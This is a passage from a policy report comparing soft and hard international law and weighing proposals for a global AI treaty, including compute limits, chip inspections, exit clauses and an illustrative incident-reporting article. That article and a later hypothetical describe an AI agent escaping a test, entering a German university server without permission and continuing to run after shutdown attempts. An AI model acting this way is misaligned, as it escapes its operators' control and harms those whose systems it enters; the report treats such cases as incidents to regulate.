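Governments have shown that they can agree on a binding cyber treaty when it targets criminals. The cybercrime convention that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024 obliges states to act against criminals and help each other's investigators. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) point out in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that China and Russia have already proposed protocols that would add many more offences, although states have yet to test the convention in practice. The norms that would restrict governments' own intelligence services and armed forces are still voluntary. Lopez Conte (2026), in *From Cyberspace to AI*, looks to this experience for lessons on military AI, where governments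 would also be regulating themselves.

### Soft law as a cheap first step

The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue that governments often have good reasons to choose soft law. It is easier to agree on, requires them to give up less sovereignty, helps states with different interests compromise, and lets them learn about a problem before they commit. Guzman (2003) argues that violating an agreement hurts a state more if the agreement is a formal treaty, has a court or is monitored. These features make promises more credible, but a government that isn't sure it can comply may prefer an agreement with fewer of them.

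The chemicals rules fit this theory best, since governments tried them as voluntary guidelines before putting them in a treaty. The theory is less useful for predicting which voluntary rules will become binding. Abbott and Snidal's reasons for starting with soft law are equally good reasons for keeping it, and governments sometimes hold back for reasons other than uncertainty. For example, the parties to the Rotterdam Convention had accepted by 2006 that chrysotile asbestos met the criteria for listing, but they still have not listed it.

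### Rules that governments use against each other

Most scholars treat soft law as a substitute for hard law or a step towards it. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, argue that states also use each kind to undermine the other. When powerful states agree, they tend to build on existing rules. When they disagree, and one would gain what the other loses, each promotes new rules in whichever forum suits it. Weaker states can do this too, usually with soft law, because they lack enough support for a treaty.

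The main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. The United States relied on the binding rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which require food safety measures to have a scientific basis. The EU promoted the Cartagena Protocol, which gives countries more room to refuse imports when the science is uncertain. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled against European delays in approving modified crops. It did not apply the protocol, partly because the United States had not joined it.

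The dispute also affected the Codex Alimentarius, an international body that writes food standards. Its standards are voluntary, but since 1995 WTO law has given them legal weight in trade disputes, so governments had more reason to contest the wording. Shaffer and Pollack call this the hardening of a soft-law regime, and they warn that it can take away the informality that made such a regime useful. They also find the reverse effect, in which competing soft rules make a hard rule less certain.

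Their argument fits the cyber talks and the weaker CCW protocol on cluster munitions that the United States and Russia backed after other governments had agreed on a ban. It explains less about the mine treaty and Kyoto, which other governments completed without the United States. Governments could make a binding rule without agreement among the major powers, but they needed that agreement for the rule to bind those powers.

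### Treaties that ask for little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that high compliance with treaties does not show that enforcement is unimportant, because states choose which treaties to make and may avoid the ones they would be tempted to break. They were responding to several scholars who had found by the 1990s that states mostly obey their treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. They compared this reasoning to that of a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals. She decides that rehearsals are useless because her district's orchestras make about as few mistakes in concerts as those in a rival district that has kept up its support for music, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

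Downs and his co-authors call a treaty "deep" if it makes states depart far from what they would have done without it. They use an example to illustrate why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. Either can gain for a while by cheating, until the other raises its tariffs again as punishment. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5%, two periods of punishment are enough to make cheating unprofitable. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the example's assumptions.

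They find the same relationship between deeper commitments and stronger enforcement in real treaties. SALT II, the second US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, had no enforcement and would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. When governments created the WTO, they made deeper trade commitments and strengthened the penalties. A country could previously veto a ruling against itself, but under the WTO, retaliation goes ahead unless every member opposes it.

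Downs and colleagues considered the Montreal Protocol shallow, noting that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before states ratified it. That description fits the protocol's early requirements for rich countries better than its later requirements for China and India. Those two countries joined when they faced trade bans and were offered money, so even the protocol's deeper requirements support the theory's central claim that deep commitments need enforcement.

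Much of the table also fits the theory. Accident warnings require little of states, the Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target, and parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention can often comply with laws they already have. The mine treaty is harder to explain, because its members destroyed tens of millions of mines without any serious threat of punishment. Perhaps they no longer needed the mines, and several did leave once they felt threatened by Russia. Downs and colleagues discount the deep cuts in nuclear and conventional weapons around 1990 because the Soviet Union was changing so fast. Each reply is plausible, but the theory is hard to test if every deep treaty without enforcement can be explained away.

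### Which conditions mattered?

Measurable harm makes it easier to set limits and catch violations. Governments could express the ozone controls in tonnes, and independent scientists could detect illegal CFC-11 in the air. But the United States still did not accept a target for carbon dioxide, which governments can measure at least as well. Governments also adopted the convention on nuclear accidents without setting a numerical threshold for a significant release.

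Starting from a tested text saves negotiators time. The Rotterdam negotiators built on a voluntary system that already worked and finished two years early. But governments kept the IAEA's reactor standards voluntary even though they were also well tested, and the Montreal negotiators agreed on binding limits without a tested set of global limits to copy.

A crisis can speed up talks when governments already want roughly the same rule, as they did after Chernobyl. After Fukushima they did not, and the talks produced only a non-binding declaration. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals, and in June the NotPetya attack spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The UN's cyber experts failed to agree on a report that June.

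Of the seven conditions, **affordable compliance** fits the cases best. States that could block a rule usually let it through when they expected compliance to be cheap, and usually resisted when the rule threatened an important industry or weapon. Chrysotile is the clearest exception, because its producers mainly fear damage to its reputation rather than the expense of complying with the treaty.

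**Benefits reserved for members** brought reluctant countries into the Montreal Protocol. The Basel Convention also restricts trade with non-members, but it allows separate agreements with them. The United States has stayed out for more than three decades and still trades waste under such agreements. Member benefits can also delay a treaty if governments have to negotiate them first, as with vaccines in the Pandemic Agreement.

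Support from the main producers helped the ozone talks once American companies wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits. Governments adopted the tobacco convention despite the cigarette industry's opposition, and they adopted the landmine treaty without several of the largest mine producers. Producers' resistance limited what both treaties achieved.

A rule that lets a majority act works best for details that most members already accept. Under the usual procedure of the 1974 convention on safety at sea, for example, changes bind members unless enough of them object, and *Treaty Amendment Procedures* counts 58 amendments to the convention. The Convention on Nuclear Safety let two-thirds of its parties adopt an amendment, but Switzerland's proposal failed because too many governments opposed it. Even if it had been adopted, any government that disliked the result could have refused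 to ratify it.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to determine whether binding rules work once governments adopt them. Steven Hoffman, who also led the studies of the tobacco convention, describes the method for Democracy Without Borders. Over ten years, his team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects with numbers. They then combined the results of the 82 better-quality studies.

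Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while those on the environment, human rights, the conduct of war, shipping and security mostly did not. Successful treaties seemed to work more by changing what governments considered normal or acceptable than through slower legal processes. Of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make the weaker kinds of treaty more effective.

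This supports Downs and colleagues on enforcement. It also gives some support to defenders of soft law, since a non-binding text can change expectations too. But "enforcement" may cover more than sanctions. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which appears to be the project's published research plan, counts public "naming and shaming" as enforcement, along with fines and legal penalties. The plan also lists enforcement and policy area among the planned comparisons, so the researchers probably chose them before seeing the results.

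The study has several limits. There are more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers have evaluated very few, probably the ones with good data. Governments don't adopt treaties or enforcement mechanisms at random. They may accept penalties mainly in fields such as trade, where they expect to benefit from keeping their promises, so adding penalties to a human rights treaty might not have the same effect. A treaty that nearly every country joins leaves few outsiders for comparison, which makes a real effect easy to miss.

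Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that environmental and human rights treaties may have done more harm than good, and that the UN convention on children's rights, for example, probably increased child labour. That is a large claim to rest on observational studies, since countries with growing child labour might have had other problems when they ratified. The failure to find intended effects is much better supported than the finding of harm. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* is more careful in its advice to policymakers, saying only that enforcement mechanisms "could" make treaties more effective.

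### What twelve cases cannot prove

Each of the seven conditions can be present or absent, which makes 128 possible combinations, but the table has only twelve cases. Nearly all seven were present by the late stages of the ozone talks, so nobody can tell from that case alone which ones were necessary. Some conditions were also partly results of the rules. For example, chemical companies developed affordable substitutes because they expected governments to limit CFCs.

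The cases aren't independent of each other. UNEP sponsored the ozone, chemicals and waste rules in the 1980s under the same director, and many of the same governments negotiated them. The cases are also well known. Nobody has a full list of the guidelines that governments adopted and then forgot, and if those were counted, the share that became binding would probably be much lower than nine in twelve.

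Triggers are also easy to find after the fact. Writers often credit Bhopal with the pesticide code and the *Khian Sea* with the Basel Convention, although governments had asked for both texts before those events. In a better test, researchers would take every voluntary text that one organisation adopted over, say, 20 years, and record which conditions were present for each without knowing whether it later became binding. Until someone does this, the conditions are better used as questions to ask about a proposal than as a formula for predicting its success.

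### When a voluntary rule works better

Some rules need no penalty because nobody gains by breaking them. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) gives this as one reason states choose soft law. If governments mainly want to follow the same rule, a clear shared text may be enough. The OECD's definition of an AI system spread this way. A country that uses its own definition makes business harder for its own companies and gains little.

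A voluntary text can also be stricter than a binding one. Chemicals were easier to list under the voluntary London Guidelines than under the treaty, and the tobacco convention's parties recommended far larger health warnings than they had been willing to require. Where knowledge changes quickly, as with methods for testing AI models, being able to revise a text without dozens of ratifications may matter more than its legal force.

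This advantage lasts only while governments believe the text will stay voluntary. The food standards became harder to negotiate once trade judges could use them. The Council of Europe may have been trying to avoid a similar problem when it stated that HUDERIA has no legal effect. But such a disclaimer weakens the kind of protection that the tobacco guidelines gave Uruguay and Australia in court.

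Governments can also combine a voluntary agreement with binding duties for particular companies, as they did with WHO's contracts under the influenza framework. This works if a company has a reason to sign, such as early access to virus samples.

Voluntary rules work worst when each participant would gain by breaking them and would lose by being the only one to comply. Anthropic's pledge to pause development lasted until the company decided its competitors would keep developing anyway. A treaty could make each participant's restraint conditional on the others' and penalize leaving, though it would not by itself remove the temptation to break the rules.

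## Proposals for a global framework treaty on AI

Researchers have proposed several global agreements on AI but disagree about how much states should have to accept at the start. Two 2024 proposals use a framework convention with protocols. A 2025 draft would ban superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task) in the main treaty. A January 2026 plan would have UN members negotiate a single document with six annexes.

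### A short convention and a strict safety protocol

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes a convention with three aims: to share the benefits of AI worldwide, to reduce its global risks, and to give people outside a few companies a say in which powerful systems are built. The convention would contain little beyond these aims, some principles and a conference of the parties, so that governments could agree on it quickly.

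The paper lists nine possible protocols, on subjects ranging from poorer countries' access to AI tools to military use and mass persuasion. It argues that promises to share income from AI are easier to obtain before anyone has made the money. One such promise, the Windfall Clause, would commit AI companies to giving away all profits above a certain level, such as 1% of global economic output. That is more than $1 trillion a year, several times what any company earns today, so signing would cost nothing for now.

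A safety protocol would come first, because the harm could be catastrophic and might be only a few years away, and because all states want to avoid it. The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible | No common restrictions |
| 2 | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets global standards |
| 3 | Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
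| 4 | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop it until better safeguards exist |

A scientific commission would estimate the risk of each type of system, and a political council would decide how much risk is acceptable. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear power, where the chance of severe damage to a reactor core must typically stay below one in 10,000 a year. Suppose the council chose the same limit for an AI catastrophe, and the commission's estimates for a new model ranged from one in a million to one in 1,000. Under the paper's cautious approach, the council would use the highest estimate and treat the model as too dangerous. This would give its developer a good reason to pay for better risk research.

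Nuclear engineers base such figures on decades of experience with reactors, but no comparable record exists for advanced AI. The paper acknowledges that the methods are in their infancy and raises the question of whether such assurance is technically possible.

Almost all of the political difficulty is in the protocol. A government could sign the convention without changing anything, but tier three would take the most capable models away from companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek and give them to a joint laboratory. The paper also does not say how the council would vote. The climate convention's members postponed deciding their own voting rules and still have not agreed on them.

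### A hybrid with duties from the start

Villalobos and Maas worry that without a common framework, governments could end up with two rival treaties. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with rules mild enough to protect their technical lead. Countries that felt excluded might then join a second treaty, perhaps led by China, with strong duties to share the benefits of AI. A framework could keep both groups in one forum by starting with general duties on both safety and benefit sharing.

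Supporters of a framework treaty see another advantage in settling the details later. When a technology is new, governments know too little to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, it may be too established to change easily. Large treaties are hard to amend, so a detailed one written now could keep today's mistakes in force for decades.

To avoid an empty framework, they would add four things to the usual design:

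- **Prohibitions where states already agree.** The treaty could forbid, for example, highly advanced systems that plan far ahead, may not share human goals or are very easy to misuse.
- **A list of protocols to negotiate,** perhaps with a deadline for each.
- **Verification from the beginning.** An international body would check compliance, or the conference of the parties would start with a basic system and improve it without a protocol.
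- **Economic incentives.** Members could make access to their markets, or to certain benefits of AI, depend on compliance.

The list of protocols is the easiest of these to adopt. The ozone and climate negotiators met their deadlines, but the negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement's annex did not. A duty to negotiate is easy to satisfy, since a government can attend every meeting and still refuse to agree.

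Agreement on the prohibitions is weaker than it appears. As evidence of agreement, Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. A government can support those words and still allow its companies to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, as several companies now do. The proposed prohibition might therefore apply to later versions of these popular products.

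They cite Hoffman and colleagues' review of 224 treaty studies as proof that economic incentives make treaties more effective, but the review did not test what happens when negotiators add market access to a safety treaty. The ozone treaty's trade bans are better evidence, though they are a single case.

### A roadmap for the United Nations

In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) want the UN's annual Dialogue to produce a "Global AI Governance Roadmap". The roadmap's six annexes would cover tests for frontier models, reliable public information, access to computing power, governments' own use of AI, the compatibility of national rules, and the roles of international institutions. Camelli and de Mooij work at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, and Norway funded the paper.

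The work would take 24 months. Governments would spend the first six agreeing on the outline and the next year developing the annexes with the UN's scientific panel. In the last six they would negotiate a final text for the General Assembly.

One of these annexes is a declaration, another a set of guidelines, and a third a paper of options, unlike the technical lists attached to a treaty. The plan refers to "enforceable" expectations for online platforms, but the General Assembly can only recommend such rules to states. Camelli and de Mooij also acknowledge that governments designed the Dialogue for discussion, not negotiation, so governments would have to change its mandate before using it to negotiate.

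The paper argues that work on climate change, migration and pandemics advanced only when governments combined scattered efforts into one agreement with annexes. The Pandemic Agreement fits this argument poorly, because a single unfinished annex is holding it up. The plan's strength is its broad membership. By the paper's count, 118 countries take no part in existing international initiatives on AI governance, and all of them can attend the Dialogue.

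### A treaty that starts with the ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that starts with a binding ban instead of non-binding guidelines. Article I of the draft forbids states to develop superintelligence or let anyone else develop it on their territory. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone.

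Since nobody knows which model would be the first superintelligence, the draft limits how much computation developers may use to train any model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones need no permission. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for its strictest rules and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow.

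An executive council would run the treaty. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and each could veto any decision. Technical annexes and the conditions for lifting the ban would come later. Those conditions might include years of proven success in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this treaty does not exist. They also list its drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, the loss of America's lead, and new surveillance powers that governments could abuse. Their appendix therefore sets out a gradual path that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, so even the strictest proposal might in practice begin much like a framework treaty.

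| Design | Binding at the start | Left for later | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention and safety protocol (2024) | General aims and a forum; strict limits for states that join the protocol | Up to eight more protocols | A council with no agreed voting rule |
| Hybrid (2024) | Some prohibitions, basic verification and a duty to negotiate | Subjects on which states disagree | Conference of the parties |
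| Superintelligence ban (2025) | The ban, limits on computation and inspections | Technical annexes and the conditions for lifting the ban | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| UN roadmap (2026) | Nothing certain | Legal force and institutions | The General Assembly |

### Illustration: a duty to report incidents

The following two texts are illustrations and do not come from any government or published draft. They show what a state gives up when a guideline on AI incidents becomes a protocol article. The guideline might read:

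> States should encourage developers of frontier AI to report serious incidents to a national authority as soon as practicable. Where appropriate, they should share information about such incidents with other states.

A protocol article on the same subject might read:

> 1. Each Party shall require developers under its jurisdiction to report a serious incident to a national authority within 72 hours of discovering it.
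> 2. The Party shall notify all other Parties within 24 hours of receiving the report, whether or not it believes the incident affects them.
> 3. An incident is serious if an AI system enters a computer system without permission, continues to operate after its operator tries to shut it down, or causes a death.
> 4. A Party may withhold details that would help others repeat the incident, but not the incident's date, its type or the developer's name.
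> 5. A Party shall answer other Parties' questions within 14 days.

| Change | What it costs a state |
|---|---|
| "Should encourage" becomes "shall require" | It needs a law that binds developers, and breaches the treaty without one |
| Fixed deadlines | It needs an office that can handle reports at any hour; California's usual limit of 15 days would be too slow |
| A list of serious incidents | It cannot dismiss a break-in as minor because nobody lost any data |
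| Notice to everyone | It can no longer decide for itself whether an incident matters abroad |
| Limits on secrecy | It may have to embarrass a leading company and reveal what that company's models can do |
| A duty to answer questions | It has to investigate, and rivals can see which questions it avoids |

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and enters a server at a German university, and an engineer shuts it down an hour later. The American government could decide under the guideline that the incident was too small to mention. Under the article, Germany would hear about it within four days of the company discovering it, and so would China if it had joined.

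Complying would take far more work for some countries than for others. Uruguay, which has no frontier developers, would need little more than a reporting law and a contact point, and would receive everyone else's warnings. The United States and China would have to file most of the reports. They would also gain most from each other's reports, but both would probably demand an exemption for military and intelligence systems. A broad exemption would let a government keep an incident secret by calling the project military.

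The article also depends on the developer telling the truth. The superintelligence draft addresses this by forbidding retaliation against people who report violations and by protecting relatives put at risk by a disclosure. Adding such a clause would strengthen the article but make it harder for governments to accept, because they would have to let their own citizens pass secrets to an international body.

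### Illustration: who could block the treaty?

Suppose a safety protocol needs 60 ratifications, the number the Pandemic Agreement requires. Negotiators could also require that the 60 states together hold 55% of the world's AI computing power, modeled on Kyoto's rule on emissions, or two-thirds, modeled on Montreal's rule on consumption.

The best-known estimate of how AI computing power is divided among countries comes from a 2025 survey of some 500 AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues. They estimated that, as of March 2025, about 75% of the surveyed computing power was in the United States, 15% in China, and about 10% in all other countries.

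| Rule | Who could block it alone | Whom it could leave unbound |
|---|---|---|
| 60 states | Nobody | The United States and China, with 90% of computing power |
| 60 states with 55% | The United States | China and other non-members, with up to 25% |
| 60 states with two-thirds | The United States | China and other non-members, with up to 25% |

A threshold based only on the number of states would be the easiest to meet and the least useful. According to figures from the UN's International Telecommunication Union, cited by Camelli and de Mooij, more than 150 countries have no major AI computing hub. Any 60 of them could bring the protocol into force without affecting any frontier model.

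The two percentage rules have the same result, because the American share is above both thresholds and the combined share of all other countries is below both. China would have no veto under either rule. It would gain one only if the threshold were above 85%, or if its share rose to more than a third under the two-thirds rule. Neither rule would therefore be enough for an American government that wanted China bound before accepting limits itself.

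Negotiators could instead name the states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries. Nine of these ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, so the treaty is still not in force. It would be less risky to let duties such as incident reporting begin after 60 ratifications, and to start the limits on AI training only when both the United States and China have joined.

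These shares are rough because the survey covered perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Chinese owners may have disclosed less than American ones. Companies have also added a lot of capacity since March 2025. The main conclusion is still fairly robust, since the United States would lose its veto under the 55% rule only if its share fell below 45%.

The treaty would also have to specify which country each data centre's computing power counts towards. According to the telecommunication agency, American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations around the world use for AI. A data centre in Norway owned by an American company would count towards Norway's share if the treaty went by location, but towards America's if it went by ownership. Negotiators would need to choose one method and a fixed date, as the Montreal Protocol did when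 it used 1986 consumption as its baseline.

### Keeping pace with the technology

Even the Montreal Protocol came two and a half years after its framework convention. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given AI capability to a third each year. At that rate, the computation needed would fall to about a sixteenth in two and a half years, so a computation limit that seemed strict when talks began could be very loose by the time governments adopted it.

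Supporters of a treaty reply that officials can update its numerical limits without a new protocol. Under the superintelligence draft, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. But the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and the United States or China could veto it at any time. The procedure therefore allows quick updates that both governments accept, but it cannot settle a disagreement between them.

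None of this speeds up the first binding rule. Preparing a text on AI incidents now could save time after an accident, as the IAEA's guidelines did after Chernobyl. Advance drafting would be less useful for limits on training, because governments disagree about whether to have any.

### The risk of an empty treaty

Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that a weak framework could create the illusion of comprehensive regulation and crowd out better solutions. States might ratify the general convention and then refuse every protocol. Some might also treat the convention's minimum duties as all that anyone can expect of them.

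They mainly reply that a minimum does not stop a government from doing more. The ozone treaties explicitly allow this, and an AI treaty could too. General duties can also become more specific later, as those in the climate convention did when the International Court of Justice interpreted them.

A treaty clause that protects stricter national laws from legal challenge does not protect them from political challenge. A government that dislikes regulation could point to the treaty as proof that it has dealt with the problem. It is hard to know how often this happens, because nobody can observe the laws that parliaments would have passed without a treaty. The danger is probably greatest for rules on stopping a dangerous model, because no country wants to adopt such rules alone.

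### If the United States or China stays out

The American government currently rejects any global body with authority over its developers, and China has offered few limits on its own. According to Scher and colleagues, an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If only these two countries stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. These rough estimates explain why the draft gives the two countries so much power.

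Market access could give outsiders a reason to join, as it did under the Montreal Protocol, but most countries rely on American and Chinese companies for AI. If Kenya and Brazil barred American AI services until the United States joined, their own businesses would suffer first. The European Union has a larger market and could apply more pressure, but it could not easily stop people from downloading a model that a foreign developer had published for free.

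The two leading countries could put far more pressure on other countries. The superintelligence draft relies on this pressure, including export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. It also provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, unspecified action to disrupt a dangerous project. Smaller countries would have little say, and may reasonably object to a treaty that lets two governments decide when to act against them.

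### Counting chips instead of capabilities

Governments have no unit for measuring dangerous AI that is as consistent as the tonne was for CFCs, since a tonne of CFCs did the same damage from one year to the next. A limit on what models can do would fit the risk better, but Scher and colleagues note that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that nobody has defined capability levels that developers could not game.

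Most designs therefore measure computation. The chips for frontier models are expensive and specialised, and a developer needs thousands of them, so large projects are hard to hide. The superintelligence draft would let anyone own up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, without inspection. Each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need two years running nonstop at full speed to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Small owners could hardly break the ban by themselves.

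Inspectors would still have to find chips companies have already bought. Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, electricity use, satellite images and tips from employees. The United States and China would not trust each other to declare everything, so each would also use its own intelligence services. Cass-Beggs and colleagues warned in 2024 that much of the technology for checking how people use chips was not yet ready.

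Better algorithms are a bigger problem because they would gradually weaken the limit. If they keep improving at the estimated rate, a model that requires 10²⁴ operations today would require only 10²² in a little over four years, an amount the draft allows without permission. The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms and more efficient chips.

The oversight of researchers is probably the proposal's most controversial part. Governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that leaving superintelligence to a few company leaders is a greater threat to freedom. That argument will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since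 others will see certain harm from the surveillance and only a speculative benefit.

An incident protocol would avoid most of these difficulties, because inspectors do not need to measure a model's intelligence to establish that it broke into a hospital's network.

### How states could leave

Finke examined the exit terms of eight earlier agreements, including the Paris Agreement and several arms treaties. None of them set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most of the exit clauses deal with a single state that wants to leave early. The United States used one in 2002 to leave a treaty with Russia on missile defence, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many members do not recognise North Korea's exit, but it still built nuclear weapons.

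Finke recommends a five-year term for a limit on AI training. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Unlike the 1985 ozone convention, this plan applies the limit first and decides later how to lift it, because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

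A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke's example is a country outside the treaty that has obtained enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. The notice period is much shorter than the year required by the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, and it would suit a member that wanted to race as well as one that feared a rival.

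Without the withdrawal clause, leaving the treaty would be legally harder, because the general law of treaties allows it only in limited cases. Finke would prefer to omit the clause if no outside country could build frontier AI. But some governments would refuse to join a treaty they could not leave, and a powerful state could leave anyway. With a fixed term, companies that expect the limit to expire could spend the five years preparing to race.

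### A bilateral deal, a club or single-issue treaties

Governments do not have to start with a global framework. The table applies the same tests to three alternatives, using the computing shares from March 2025.

| Option | Time to agree | Computing power covered | How members check compliance | If a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal between the United States and China | Depends on two governments | About 90% | Inspections and their own intelligence services | The deal ends |
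| Club without either country | Could be short | About 10% at most | Mutual inspections, with few frontier models to inspect | The others can continue |
| Single-issue treaty on incidents | Could be short, especially after an accident | Depends on who joins | Developers' reports, victims and whistleblowers | The others still warn each other |
| Framework with protocols | Probably years for each protocol | Depends on who joins each protocol | Different for each protocol | It can leave one protocol and keep its seat in the forum |

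A bilateral deal is the best option for limiting the largest training runs because it needs the fewest signatures and covers most of the relevant computing power. The two governments could model it on American and Soviet arms treaties, under which each side checked the other's compliance. But the deal would give other countries no vote and no share of the benefits, and it might work only until another developer caught up. The two governments would then have to negotiate a wider treaty or force other countries to comply.

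A club of willing states could start without waiting for the United States or China. Its members could require independent tests for any model sold in their markets, which would affect some foreign developers. The club could not stop an American or Chinese company from training a model at home. A club of rich countries might also encourage the rival bloc that Villalobos and Maas want to avoid, unless it offered poorer countries a benefit for joining, such as computing power.

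Single-issue treaties have the best record for speed. Governments could adopt an agreement on incident reports without first settling who benefits from AI or who may build it. But separate treaties make bargains across subjects harder. A country that wants access to computing power has nothing to trade if the only treaty under negotiation concerns safety. Several treaties might also impose conflicting rules on the same few chipmakers and AI companies.

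A framework makes such bargains easier, but as the pandemic talks show, it can also let a dispute over one subject delay all the others. Governments could avoid this by making the incident treaty a separate agreement and bringing it under a framework later. Scher and colleagues likewise expect that the contents of their draft would be split among several agreements. They cite nuclear weapons, for which governments created the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the American–Soviet arms limits separately over 35 years.
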